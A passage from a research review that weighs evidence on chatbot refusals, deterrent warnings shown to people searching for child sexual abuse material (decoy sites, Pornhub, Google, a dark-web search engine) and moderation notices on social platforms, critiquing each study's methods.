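This result is hard to take literally, because the model had 23 explanatory variables for 36 students, far too many for stable estimates. Each history also ended when the student donated it, so a student who used ChatGPT again the next morning still counted as having stopped. Contradictory and wrong answers had an even lower ratio, 0.01, but errors are unlikely to keep people using a chatbot. More likely, students with long histories had more time to run into errors and limitations of every kind.

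The weekly result is somewhat more believable, but the timing of assignments could also explain it. A student who works hard on an assignment will use ChatGPT heavily, meet more of its limitations, hand the work in, and then use it less. The two examples of individual students are more useful than either statistic because they show that both reactions occur, though not how often.

Neither set of logs tracks users across products. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) studies switching indirectly, using votes from LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena. It models how the risk of a refusal affects which AI model people choose and whether they make risky requests at all, then estimates how moderation policies would affect market shares. These estimates can indicate which way demand would move. But LMArena voters lose nothing by preferring another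 model, while ChatGPT users who leave may lose saved conversations and a paid subscription, so the shares who would actually switch could be quite different.

### Tone and repetition

People may resist a blunt message. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) tested this with chatbots in *Polite But Boring?*. They asked 158 people to imagine themselves in everyday situations, such as planning an unhealthy meal or watering the garden with a hose. Each participant used a prepared message to tell a chatbot what they intended to do, and the chatbot advised against it. It was direct with some people ("You should not use a hosepipe") and politely suggested an alternative to others. With a third group, it expressed disapproval as if by accident, hesitated and corrected itself.

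Direct advice provoked the most resistance and was the least persuasive. Polite advice angered participants less, felt less like a threat to their freedom, and was generally the most persuasive, but they found it dull. The accidental slips were more surprising and funnier, but they provoked some resistance and fell between the other two in persuasiveness.

These results favour a polite policy warning, with two reservations. First, people can easily overlook a dull message, and the participants in this experiment had little else to look at. Second, the researchers measured what people said they intended to do in an imaginary situation, which may be a poor guide to whether they would repeat a request. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier study of people refusing a friend's request, in which softer wording seemed more polite but did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again. Similarly,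 a company could make its warnings more pleasant without making them more effective.

In some research, a request worked better when the speaker added that the other person was free to decline. A company can't honestly say this in a policy warning, because users aren't free to break the rule, and suggesting otherwise would mislead them about what might happen to their accounts. But it can explain which related requests it allows, so that users keep some choice.

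Repeating a message word for word might make resistance worse. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, describe a pattern they call refusal looping. In their example, a user says stealing from a shop is fine because the shop has insurance. The chatbot replies that it cannot encourage illegal behaviour. The user argues that it isn't hurting anyone, and the chatbot repeats the same sentence.

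The researchers tested five chatbots in conversations with an AI model instead of real people. The model played users with personalities drawn from 298 dialogues on ethically sensitive subjects. GPT-4o did most of the scoring. Three people also rated 70 of the conversations, and their scores correlated only moderately with GPT-4o's (0.47).

More importantly, the simulated users' anger cannot be treated as a reaction to the repetition, because they were instructed to express blame or frustration around the middle of the conversation and to challenge the chatbot directly soon afterwards. They would have escalated even if the chatbot had never repeated itself. Deng and colleagues therefore show that some chatbots get stuck repeating themselves under pressure, but not how this affects people. The closest human evidence is Nahar and colleagues' finding that explanations stopped helping after more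 refusals, but the people in that study were not arguing with the system.

### The warning itself remains untested

These studies compared refusals with answers, or one style of reply with another, but none tested the effect of adding a policy warning. Most asked ordinary people how they felt. In the experiments, the requests were harmless or participants only pretended to have bad intentions. Kireyev's logs contain real attempts to get around refusals, but they come from research sites, not from the ChatGPT interface that showed orange warning boxes. People who saw one of those boxes usually also saw a refusal or an answer, and no published experiment has measured what effect the box added.

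Kireyev suggests applying the same method to other features of a model's replies that vary by chance, such as length or hedging. The method would be hard to apply to warnings, because the classifier that triggers them normally gives the same text the same score. Nearly everyone who types a given request would get the warning, or almost no one would, which leaves no matching groups of warned and unwarned users to compare.

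A company could avoid this problem without an experiment by comparing messages that score just above and just below the warning threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with Facebook comments. The model would have to treat messages on both sides of the threshold alike, and the result would apply only to borderline requests, where false positives are probably most common. For plainly harmful requests, the company would still need a holdout group.

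## Warnings to people searching for child sexual abuse material

No chat company has published a test of its warnings on people with clearly harmful aims, but researchers have studied similar warnings on some search engines and pornography sites, which appear when someone enters words associated with CSAM. Many of the people who see these warnings are trying to break the law, whereas Zheng and colleagues assigned motives to the participants in their chatbot experiment.

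The main evidence comes from decoy websites, a chatbot on Pornhub, a change to Google's warning, and an experiment on a dark-web search engine. Only the decoy experiments randomly withheld the warning from some people. Joel Scanlan, who evaluated OpenAI's trial of deterrent messages, worked on all four projects, so the studies are less independent than they look.

### Decoy websites

For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) ran a decoy men's fitness website and advertised it on social media to young Australian men. They placed a fake advert among the real ones on the site. It promoted a second, fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Over seven months, 528 people clicked on the advert. The software randomly sent them either straight to the fake site's front page or first to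 a full-screen warning that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. For some visitors, the warning included a short animation of a man being arrested. Anyone who then tried to enter the fake site saw a message that it was down for maintenance.

| | Clicked the advert | Reached the front page | Tried to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 | 61 (60%) |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 | 76 (43%) |
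| Text and animation | 249 | 117 | 94 (38%) |

The visitors didn't know researchers were watching, so they had no reason to behave better for the study. Both warnings clearly deterred people, though the five-point difference between them could be due to chance.

About half of the warned visitors turned back at the warning. Of those who clicked past it, almost 80% tried to enter, compared with 64% of the unwarned visitors who reached the same page. The hesitant visitors in the warned group had already left, so those who remained were more determined on average. A chat company that studied only the users who continued after a warning would see the same pattern and might wrongly conclude that its warnings backfire.

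Warned visitors had two pages where they could change their minds and unwarned visitors had only one, so some warned visitors may have left because of the extra page and not because of what it said. Including another group that saw a neutral page, such as a notice that they were leaving the fitness site, would have shown how much the words mattered.

In other experiments on the fitness site, the fake advert was for "barely legal" pornography, which presents adult performers as having just turned 18. The researchers used it as a stand-in for CSAM because advertising real abuse material, or pretending to, would have raised serious legal and ethical problems. They chose this genre because of evidence that some people progress from it to CSAM. *Online messages to reduce users' engagement with child sexual abuse material*, a literature review by the same group (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues),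 reports that many researchers have found this progression from legal pornography, and from this kind in particular.

*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) studied 474 participants. About three quarters of the men who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 35% to 47% of those who saw one of three warnings. An earlier paper with 419 participants, *Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021), found smaller effects. Between 48% and 62% of warned visitors still tried to enter, compared with 73% of those who saw no warning.

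These two papers probably share a control group, so the second does not fully confirm the first. Each has 100 unwarned visitors, and the figures in both imply that 73 of them tried to enter. Smith (2024), in *Chatbots and warning messages*, describes a single experiment with one control group and seven warnings, the same number of warnings as in the two papers combined. If those 100 men were unusually keen to enter, both papers overstate the effect, although the gap between warned and unwarned visitors is too wide to be due entirely to chance.

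Using barely legal pornography as a stand-in also limits how far the results apply to CSAM. Most viewers of barely legal pornography have not considered that it might be illegal, so a warning gives them new information. Someone who types an explicit request for images of child abuse already knows that it is illegal. The men in the experiments had also made little effort to find the pornography, since they had only clicked on an advert while reading about fitness. The experiments are good evidence that a warning can deter curious people, but it would probably deter fewer of those who set out to find abuse material.

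### The reThink chatbot on Pornhub

In February 2021, Pornhub's owner, now called Aylo, began showing a warning to people in the UK who searched for banned words. The warning appeared in place of results and referred people to Stop It Now, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's anonymous helpline. In March 2022, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, added a chatbot called reThink to the warning page. The chatbot followed a script, and about 80% of the people who used it only pressed its buttons.

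Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. The figure counts sessions, about 2.2 million of them, not people. A session is everything that Pornhub can link to one tracking cookie in one browser, which might cover an hour or several months. Clearing cookies, browsing privately or switching devices starts a new session. A person who searched for CSAM on two evenings could therefore count as two successes for the warning. People who look for illegal material have good reason to browse privately, so this probably happened often. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, cite the same 82% as a share of users rather than sessions.

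The evaluation also had no control group. Everyone in the UK who searched for a banned word got the warning, and Aylo supplied no data from before the warning was introduced. Nobody knows how many people would have tried a second banned word if the first had returned no results and no warning. The number may have been small, because sessions with one warning contained 25 searches on average, so the banned search was usually an exception, and some banned words were ambiguous. Other people may have switched to words that were not on Aylo's list, and the evaluation would count them as having stopped.

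The evidence about the chatbot is somewhat better, because Aylo turned it off for four weeks in July 2023 and left the warning in place. Banned words made up 0.101% of searches in July 2021, before the chatbot existed, 0.080% in July 2022, when it was running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when it was off. We would expect this pattern if the chatbot deterred some people. But Aylo had also rewritten the warning twice in the two months before the shutdown, and after the chatbot returned in August, the rate was not significantly different from the rate in the original warning-only period. Banned searches became less common over the two years. Scanlan and colleagues attribute part of that fall to the project, but they could not tell how much without another site or country for comparison.

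Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website. The helpline could identify 46 people who had contacted it after seeing the chatbot or warning. Requests became rarer over time, perhaps because many viewers had seen the chatbot before.

Staff notes on these contacts show that people reacted differently to the same message. Some callers panicked and thought they were on a watch list or would go to prison. Some wanted help to change. Others wanted the helpline to remove the warning so they could carry on, and became angry when staff couldn't. Smith describes a man called Alex, who said he had searched only for legal pornography about domination. The warning made him so anxious that it affected his sleep and eating. He called twice and said he had stopped watching pornography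 altogether. If he was telling the truth, the warning was a false positive, yet he would probably appear as a success in the session data.

At the other extreme, people kept searching after seven warnings in about 0.15% of the warned sessions, or some 3,400 sessions in a year.

### Google's new warning

Since 2013, Google has shown a box above the results of searches for child sexual abuse material. In most countries, the old version mainly told people where to report the material, which helped people who had come across it by accident more than people looking for it. Google designed a new version with outside experts and introduced it in 11 regions in February 2025. This version explains that the material is illegal and harmful and that looking for it has serious consequences. Its most prominent part directs searchers to confidential help in their own country.

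Umbach and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, measured how often people who had made one such search made another in the same session. Their difference-in-differences analysis of just over a million sessions compared the change in nine countries that got the new box with the change in five European countries where Google showed no box before or after. The share of sessions with a repeat search was 3.8 percentage points lower than the researchers would have expected under the old box, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

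The study estimates the effect of replacing an old warning box with a new one, not the effect of having a warning at all, even though the comparison countries had no box. In an invented example, repeat searches fall from 30% to 25% in the countries with the new box and from 36% to 35% in the countries without one. The estimated effect is four percentage points, the difference between the two falls. The old box may have caused the initial six-point gap, or Danes and Germans may search differently. The method cannot separate these explanations, so the estimate excludes that gap.

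The 3.8 points are therefore what the new box added to the effect of the old one. Having any box at all could have a much larger effect, so comparing this figure with the gaps of 11 to 38 points in the decoy experiments does not show that warnings hardly work on real searchers.

The paper doesn't give the starting rate, so it's unclear whether 3.8 points is a large improvement. If 40% of people searched again with the old box, the new one stopped about a tenth of them. If 10% searched again, the new one stopped more than a third of them.

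In the data from before the change, repeat searches followed the same trend in both groups of countries. That data covered less than four weeks, partly because Google limits how long it keeps sensitive records. An analysis of European countries alone found a larger fall of 5.6 points. The researchers also compared languages within a country, such as English and Spanish searches in the United States, but could not use this comparison because the trends already differed before the change.

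A news story also distorted the results. In March 2025, police in Denmark arrested a former politician in a CSAM case, and many Danes searched for news about it. Google's classifier probably counted many of those searches as attempts to find abuse material. People who look up a news story tend to search once, so for about two weeks the comparison countries seemed to have fewer persistent searchers and the new box seemed less effective. This must happen on a smaller scale all the time. The old box appeared about 20 million times a month, and some people who saw it were only following the news.

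In the nine countries, 0.73% of sessions included a click on a button for a help service. In the UK, where the old box already had a button for Stop It Now, the share of sessions with a click rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. This suggests the wording and position of an offer matter, although other things may have changed between the two months. The helplines' own records also show an increase, with visits attributed to the box rising by about 33 a day at Stop It Now in the UK and by about six a day at its Australian counterpart. The true numbers may be higher, because some people will have phoned instead or come back later.

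Google changed the wording, layout and links together, so the study cannot show which changes mattered. Umbach and colleagues recommend that companies run randomised trials when they introduce warnings like this.

### Nine messages on a dark-web search engine

Safe Online (2026), which funds work in this field, points out that most research on these warnings has examined whether they stop a search in the moment, and little has examined whether they get people to seek help. An experiment on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, focuses on whether people seek help. The dark web consists of sites that people reach through Tor, a network that hides who and where they are. Ahmia blocks 1,281 search terms, including ones as broad as "porn", and shows a warning page instead of results.

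*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine messages on that page, each with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. One neutral message only described the programme. The other eight covered four themes: the law, the harm to children, the searcher's ability to change, and the distress that searching may cause the searcher. Each theme had a negative version stressing the risk or harm and a positive version stressing what a person could gain from getting help.

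On most days, Ahmia showed the same message all day and switched to another the next day. Every tenth day, it chose a message at random for each search. These days give the fairest comparison because similar people saw different messages on the same day. Ahmia showed 162,873 warnings over the seven random days. People clicked the help link 12.2% of the time after the neutral message, and more often after each of the other eight.

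People were most likely to click when shown the negative message about harm, which included the sentence "Searching for and viewing sexual images of children adds to that harm." They clicked on about 20% of these warnings, and the odds of a click (clicks divided by non-clicks) were 1.76 times as high as for the neutral message. People were least likely to click when shown the messages about distress.

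Ahmia displayed more than 3 million warnings over the 140 days of the study. The click rate was 8.73% in the 70 days before the new messages and 15.67% in the 70 days after. The new wording may account for only about half of this rise, because Ahmia redesigned the page at the same time. The old page had several stacked panels, including a survey invitation, while the new one had a single panel with the self-help programme at the top. The neutral message, which made little attempt to persuade, had a click rate 3.4 percentage points higher than the old page.

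A click doesn't prove that someone stopped. The person may have been curious, clicked the most prominent link hoping for search results, or read two lines and gone back to searching. To protect its users' anonymity, Ahmia keeps no record linking a click to what the same person did later. The researchers could check only whether banned searches became a smaller share of all searches, and they detected no change. That share also didn't differ reliably between messages. The estimate was imprecise, and is compatible with anything from the odds of a banned search falling by a quarter to their rising by an eighth. The new messages may have stopped some people, but the experiment gives no evidence that they did.

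Ahmia's click rate was about 20 times Google's. The difference probably comes more from the two pages than from the people using them. Google puts its box above a list of ordinary results, whereas Ahmia's page offers little else to click on. The rates also measure different things, since Google's is a share of sessions and Ahmia's is a share of individual warnings. A company comparing its own click rate with either figure would need to know how that figure was calculated.

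### Threats and offers of help

Threats worked slightly better in the decoy experiments. In the 2021 paper, about half of the men still tried to enter after reading that police could trace them or that the material might be illegal, compared with up to 62% of those who read about harm. In the 2024 paper, 35% tried to enter after a threatening message with a picture, about 40% after an offer of help without a picture, and 47% after an offer of help with one. With fewer than 140 men in each group, the five-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the 12-point gap is borderline. The literature review by Prichard and colleagues concludes that offers of help work just as well as warnings about the police. That is a fair reading, but small experiments could easily miss a modest difference.

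On Ahmia, the harm message did best and the messages about the law came in the middle. Different measures may explain much of the disagreement with the decoy experiments, which measured how many people turned back, while the measure on Ahmia was clicks on a link. The setting also matters, because threats of arrest are less believable on Tor, where people know that police will struggle to trace them.

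People are also poor judges of which warnings will work on them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a study in which participants ranked possible warnings for a search engine and expected messages about distress and the ability to change to be the best at getting people to seek help. When people searching on Ahmia saw such messages, the ones about distress did worst of the eight tested. A company that chose its wording by asking a panel of users could easily pick an ineffective warning.

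A warning can contain both a threat and an offer of help, as Google's new box does. OpenAI's November 2026 warning in ChatGPT also explains the consequences and directs users to help. No one yet knows whether a combined message works better than either part alone.

### Whether people stop or go elsewhere

None of these studies could track people who moved to another site. Umbach and colleagues note that in Google's logs, someone who gives up looks the same as someone who closes the page and opens a Tor browser.

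Many people stayed on Pornhub after the warning. Sessions that began with a banned search included 80% fewer searches than other warned sessions but about as many videos, so some people may have accepted legal pornography as a substitute. But a person can leave Pornhub open and look for illegal material in another tab, so staying on the site doesn't rule out displacement. Aylo also owns YouPorn and Redtube, and could at least have checked whether banned searches rose on those sites when it introduced the chatbot on Pornhub.

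A warning can still be useful if it drives some people elsewhere. Someone put off by a warning on Google must install new software and learn their way around before they can search the dark web, and some people won't bother. Those who do may find more material and fewer warnings, a worse outcome than if they had stayed on Google. Search companies could work together to measure switching between search engines. If Google introduced a warning in randomly chosen regions, Microsoft could count banned searches on Bing in the same places. A fall on Google with a matching rise on Bing would be strong evidence that people had switched.

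Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 people who were searching for CSAM. Among those who had seen a warning, 17% said that they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said that they had reflected on or changed their behaviour. The last figure combines people who stopped for good with people who felt uneasy for a minute, and respondents may have wanted to present themselves well. But the survey could also understate the effect of warnings, because a survey of people who are still searching leaves out anyone who stopped after their first warning.

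A larger dark-web survey by the same Finnish charity is less encouraging. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, commissioned the survey and reports the results in *Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2026). The survey received 20,592 responses, and 34% of respondents recalled seeing a warning. Many said that they were indifferent to the warnings or ignored them, though a significant number said that a warning had made them reflect or change. 19% said that a platform had penalised or banned them. If these penalties were for the same behaviour, they evidently did not stop it, and some of these people may have moved to the dark web as a result.

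Interviews with known offenders are even less encouraging. Most participants in *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* had never seen a warning. The few who had seen one online closed the page, clicked back or ignored it. One remembered a message about illegal images and said "I carried on." But researchers who interview people after an arrest will rarely meet anyone who stopped because of a warning.

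### What is different in a chat product

Warnings about CSAM already appear in some AI products. Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted* describes Project Intercept, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's work with technology companies on warnings. It lists AI chatbot spaces among the places where the warnings run, and reports that almost 700,000 people have sought support through the project. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Project Intercept Impact Report* (2026) also refers to warnings on emerging AI platforms. But the project's totals also cover search engines, social media and file storage, so we can learn little from them about chat.

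Most people use ChatGPT through an account, often with an email address and sometimes a payment card. OpenAI can close the account or report its owner, so a threat should be more believable there than on Tor. But the offer of help may be less appealing. Google emphasises in its box that the services are confidential and anonymous, because fear and shame keep people away from them. A user who has just read that OpenAI may report them could be reluctant to click a link in the same window. The company could also display a phone number and web address for people to use on another device, though it would then not know how many sought help.

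Accounts would also let OpenAI follow persistence over weeks or months, which Pornhub's cookies and Google's sessions do not reliably allow.

Chat products also generate material, while search engines find material that already exists. Google, Pornhub and Ahmia all block or filter results, so in that respect they resemble ChatGPT more than the decoy sites do. But a person whose search fails has to think of another term or go to another site, while a chat user whose request fails can argue with the model, add a fictional setting, or build up to the same request over several messages. Each new attempt takes very little effort, so users may persist more in chat than on a search engine.

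The harm message that worked best on Ahmia could also be less persuasive in chat. It relies on the fact that people who look for abuse images add to the suffering of real children, but someone who asks a model for an invented image may tell themselves that no child is involved. In Protect Children's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*, which covers the larger survey, 35% of respondents reported viewing or creating AI-generated abuse material. Half of those were involved in commissioning or producing it for profit, and a link to counselling is unlikely to interest people who do it for money.

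Almost everyone knows that CSAM is illegal, and few people would defend it. The rules in most other policy areas, such as malware or violent fiction, are less clear and much harder to apply. A security engineer who asks how an exploit works may think that a warning is mistaken, and may be right. People who write malware also have no equivalent of Stop It Now, so a warning can offer them little besides a threat. The findings about help are more relevant to requests about self-harm, where support services exist.

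Some warnings could also be more useful when the line between allowed and forbidden requests is unclear, because many people who ask a chatbot for something forbidden may not know that a rule exists, unlike people who search for CSAM.

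## Notices to people who post on social platforms

Meta's survey of first-time offenders suggested that many people who post on social platforms also break rules they don't know. A platform can tell people about its rules before they write, while they write, when they press send, or after it removes the post. Researchers have run large experiments at several of these points, on real users posting for their own reasons.

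### Rules shown to everyone

The best test of displaying the rules comes from Reddit's science forum, which had 13.5 million subscribers in 2016. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes how software placed a notice at the top of some discussions and not others for 29 days. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 newcomers' comments. The moderators arranged not to know which discussions had the notice, so that it couldn't influence what they removed. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and gave their number as 1,200.

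Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. The notice raised this by about eight percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70%, so moderators may have had more to remove. At these rates, 100 comments without the notice would include about 48 violations, and the corresponding 170 with it would include about 66.

Matias could observe only people who commented, so the notice may have improved people's behaviour or attracted people who were already better behaved. Either outcome is welcome on a forum, but a chat company would care more about the difference because it wants to know whether a notice changes what its existing users ask for.

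General appeals to good behaviour seem to do less. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven messages, or none, as they entered a simulated social media feed. The messages covered themes such as empathy, reputation and what other people approve of. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. The science forum's notice was more specific, and people saw it in the discussion they were about to join. A standing notice asking people to use a chatbot responsibly is probably more like the messages that failed.

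### Checks on a draft

Reddit also lets moderators check posts while people write them. A forum for questions, for example, can require every title to end with a question mark. If a draft breaks the rule, the writer sees a message and may be unable to submit the post until they fix it. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) randomly gave this feature to some of the 97,616 people who started a post in 33 forums, and followed each person for 28 days.

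| Outcome | Change with the feature |
|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | −13% |
| Posts removed automatically | −34.9% |
| Posts removed by moderators | +2.7% (could be chance) |
| Posts still up after 72 hours | +5.8% |

People submitted fewer posts, but more of them stayed up. Many of the rules concerned format, and people have no reason to resist being told that they left out a question mark.

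Less encouragingly, moderators removed about as many posts as before even though submissions fell by 13%, so the share of submitted posts they removed rose by about 18%. Some writers may have fixed only what the software checked. Or the software may previously have removed posts with several faults before moderators saw them. In both cases, a post could pass the automatic check and still break the rules. A chat company that used the same classifier to trigger its warnings and to measure their success would miss this, because it would have no separate check like the moderators' review.

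### A prompt at the moment of sending

In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt on people who were about to post an offensive reply. When a user pressed the reply button, a classifier scored the text. If the score was high enough, the user saw the reply again and could send, edit or delete it. The prompt didn't threaten a penalty, so it was milder than most policy warnings. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports the results for 219,052 users over six weeks, half of whom never saw the prompt. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

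False positives were rare. Before the trial, a majority of reviewers agreed with the classifier on 95% of a sample of replies. Even so, people sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22%, and cancelled 9%.

The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals and judged 37 less offensive, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive. In 23 cases the user had made no substantial change, and in 18 they had only disguised a swearword, for instance with asterisks. Overall, the prompt led people to cancel or soften about 17% of the replies that triggered it.

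Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than users in the other group, but just as many replies overall. This figure is well below 17% partly because only about a third of offensive replies qualified for a prompt. Twitter showed each person no more than two prompts a day.

The prompt also seemed to affect what people wrote later. The number of users who wrote at least two qualifying replies was 4.3% lower in the prompted group, and the number who wrote at least five was 12.9% lower. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 20%, but its table supports 12.9%.) Based on the published counts, roughly a quarter of the total reduction came from people writing fewer such replies, and the rest came from replies they cancelled or cleaned up when prompted.

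This later effect may be partly an illusion, because the classifier that triggered the prompts also counted the later offensive replies. Someone who learned which words triggered the prompt and then disguised them would be counted as having improved. There is some sign of a real improvement in how other people responded. Of the responses to prompted users' replies, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the other group. But the two sets of replies were not quite comparable, because prompted users had cancelled some of theirs and nobody could respond to those.

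Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt and fewer each time after that. Users who eventually saw it five or more times were just as likely to cancel the first time as those who saw it only once, so frequent offenders were not indifferent from the start. Katsaros and colleagues suggest changing the prompt's wording and design over time to keep people's attention.

### Deleting a comment and hiding it

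Once a comment is public, a platform can delete it and warn the author, or hide it without telling them. The study of Facebook's deletion threshold, described earlier, found that deletion with a warning roughly halved further violations by first-time offenders over the next week. But those users also wrote about a third fewer comments that week, so part of the drop came from posting less.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed some of the Facebook users for longer. Deletion had prevented an average of 0.14 violations per user after two weeks, 0.20 after three and 0.19 after four. These are running totals, so the fourth week seems to have added nothing, although the estimates are imprecise. By then users were commenting about as much as they would have without the deletion. The reduction in violations lasted longer than the drop in activity, but it may have ended within a month.

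People who had broken the rules before also received a one-day suspension from posting. The researchers excluded that day from their count, which avoids the way a pause would distort ChatGPT's figures. In the following week, deletion prevented about 0.11 violations per repeat offender, almost the same as for first-time offenders, who were warned but not suspended. This hints that the suspension had little added effect after it ended. However, repeat offenders are a different group, and the estimate for them has a wide margin of error.

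Hiding comments had no detectable effect on the people who wrote them. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, suggest this is because Facebook told people when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them. If they are right, much of deletion's effect comes from the notice. But Facebook set a lower score threshold for hiding comments than for deleting them, so the hidden ones were milder on average. Deletion also removes a comment completely, while readers can still find a hidden one by changing a setting.

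Grüning and Katsaros also ran two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the first, the company hid comments only after somebody had reported them, and people saw 12% fewer offensive comments. In the second, it scored posts as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. In both trials, people visited, read and posted about as much as the comparison group, and wrote about as many offensive posts and comments.

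Nextdoor randomised readers in these trials, and an author's post disappeared from the test group's screens whichever group the author was in. The trials therefore tested whether people who see less rudeness become less rude themselves. They don't show that silent moderation fails to change authors' behaviour. Even on the question they tested, the result is weaker than the sample size suggests. Offensive comments were so rare that, judging by the study's own estimate of its sensitivity, it would reliably have detected only a change of about half or more.

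Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge that nobody has yet directly tested the version they recommend, which would hide a post and tell its author.

### Explaining a removal

Many people don't understand why a platform removed their post. For *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason, and 29% expressed frustration. A few had deliberately provoked the removal to annoy the moderators.

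Explaining why a post was removed appears to help prevent later violations. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. In a study of about 10,000 Reddit users, described by the UF Warrington College of Business, users committed fewer violations and wrote better posts after a removal, and the improvement was greater when they received an explanation.

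In both studies, the moderators chose who received an explanation. They may have made more effort with people who seemed sincere and who would have improved anyway. Forums whose moderators have time to write explanations may also have clearer rules.

Researchers disagree about which explanations work best. A review by Grüning and Kamin (2025), *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety*, reports that longer explanations had a stronger effect, and that it made no difference whether a person or a bot delivered them. By contrast, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied 11.8 million Reddit explanations from 2021 to 2025 and found higher compliance after explanations from bots than from people. Users counted as compliant if they neither sharply reduced their posting nor had an unusually large share of later posts removed. Longer explanations were associated with more repeat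 violations, especially when the original post was harmful or illegal.

The messages may not have caused either pattern in the newer study. More than half of the bots' explanations concerned accounts that were too new, unverified or short of reputation points, and these users can often comply just by waiting. The bots' advantage also appeared within each type of violation, but bots probably handle the clearer cases of each type and leave the disputed ones to people. Moderators may write longer messages to users who have done something worse or are already arguing.

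Everyone in the newer study received an explanation, so it can't show whether giving one is better than giving none. Its most useful finding for a chat company may be that messages that set out the reasoning were associated with fewer repeat violations when the problem was formatting, where the user could see exactly what to correct. Many requests that a chatbot flags by mistake are similarly easy to fix, because the user only needs to add context.

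### Threatening suspension

A Twitter experiment comes closer to the account warnings that chat companies send. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues collected new accounts that had used hateful words in July 2020 and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. They then selected 4,327 followers of 27 suspended users. Each follower had used a hateful word in at least 3% of their recent tweets. They randomly sent each follower one of six warnings or none. The warnings said that Twitter had suspended someone the person followed and that they could be next.

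Before being warned, the people studied posted hateful tweets about 7% of the time. A warning lowered that share by 0.7 percentage points, or about a tenth, over the following week, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). The effect had faded a month later. The researchers measured hatefulness with a fixed list of words, so anyone who began misspelling a slur would have appeared to post less hate.

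The most polite message had the largest effect, a fall of 15% to 20%. It told people "you have every right to express yourself" before warning them that hate speech could lead to suspension. The messages that stressed what people would lose with their accounts had the smallest effect, which could have been due to chance. The ranking is uncertain because only about 600 people received each message. But if fear of losing an account explained the effect, the messages about that loss should have ranked near the top. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language.

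The polite message's success fits the chatbot experiment in which polite advice provoked less resistance than direct advice. It also suggests how a company could respect users' freedom without pretending a rule is optional. The message acknowledged a right people really had and then told them the consequence.

The researchers posted the warnings as public tweets from accounts they had created, each with about 100 followers. A warning from Twitter itself would have been more believable, because Twitter can carry out the threat. It might also have provoked more anger, and the researchers urged the company to test for this before adopting such warnings.

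### How many people stop without a warning

YouTube and Meta point out that a large majority of warned users never break the rules again, or don't within 60 days. The experiments on Twitter and Facebook show that this share can also be high among users who received no warning.

About 109,400 people in the half of Twitter's trial that was never shown the prompt wrote at least one reply that would have triggered it. By the end of the trial, 62% of them had not written another, compared with 64% of the people who saw the prompt. Before rounding, the difference was less than two percentage points, so reporting only the 64% would be accurate but would make the prompt seem much more effective than it was.

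The Facebook figures are similar. Users whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold, most of whom received no warning, averaged 0.23 further violations in the next week, so at least 77% of them had none. Meta's figure of nearly 80% covers 60 days and other kinds of violation, so the difference between the two doesn't measure the effect of a warning. But the comparison makes it hard to treat 80% as impressive in itself.

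Measuring only the share of users who never reoffend can also make a notice look less useful than it is. Twitter's prompt barely changed whether people wrote a second offensive reply, but it had a larger effect on how many wrote a fifth. Someone who goes from ten violations to five has improved a lot, but counts as a failure if the company checks only whether they reoffended. Companies should therefore also publish the total number of violations per user, for both the warned group and the holdout.

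Grüning and Katsaros point out that platforms under public criticism often defend themselves by listing their safety features. Meta, for instance, answered a whistleblower's testimony by saying it had introduced more than 30 tools to help teenagers and families. Reporting a reoffending rate without a comparison group defends a platform in the same way.

### Altered spellings and coded words

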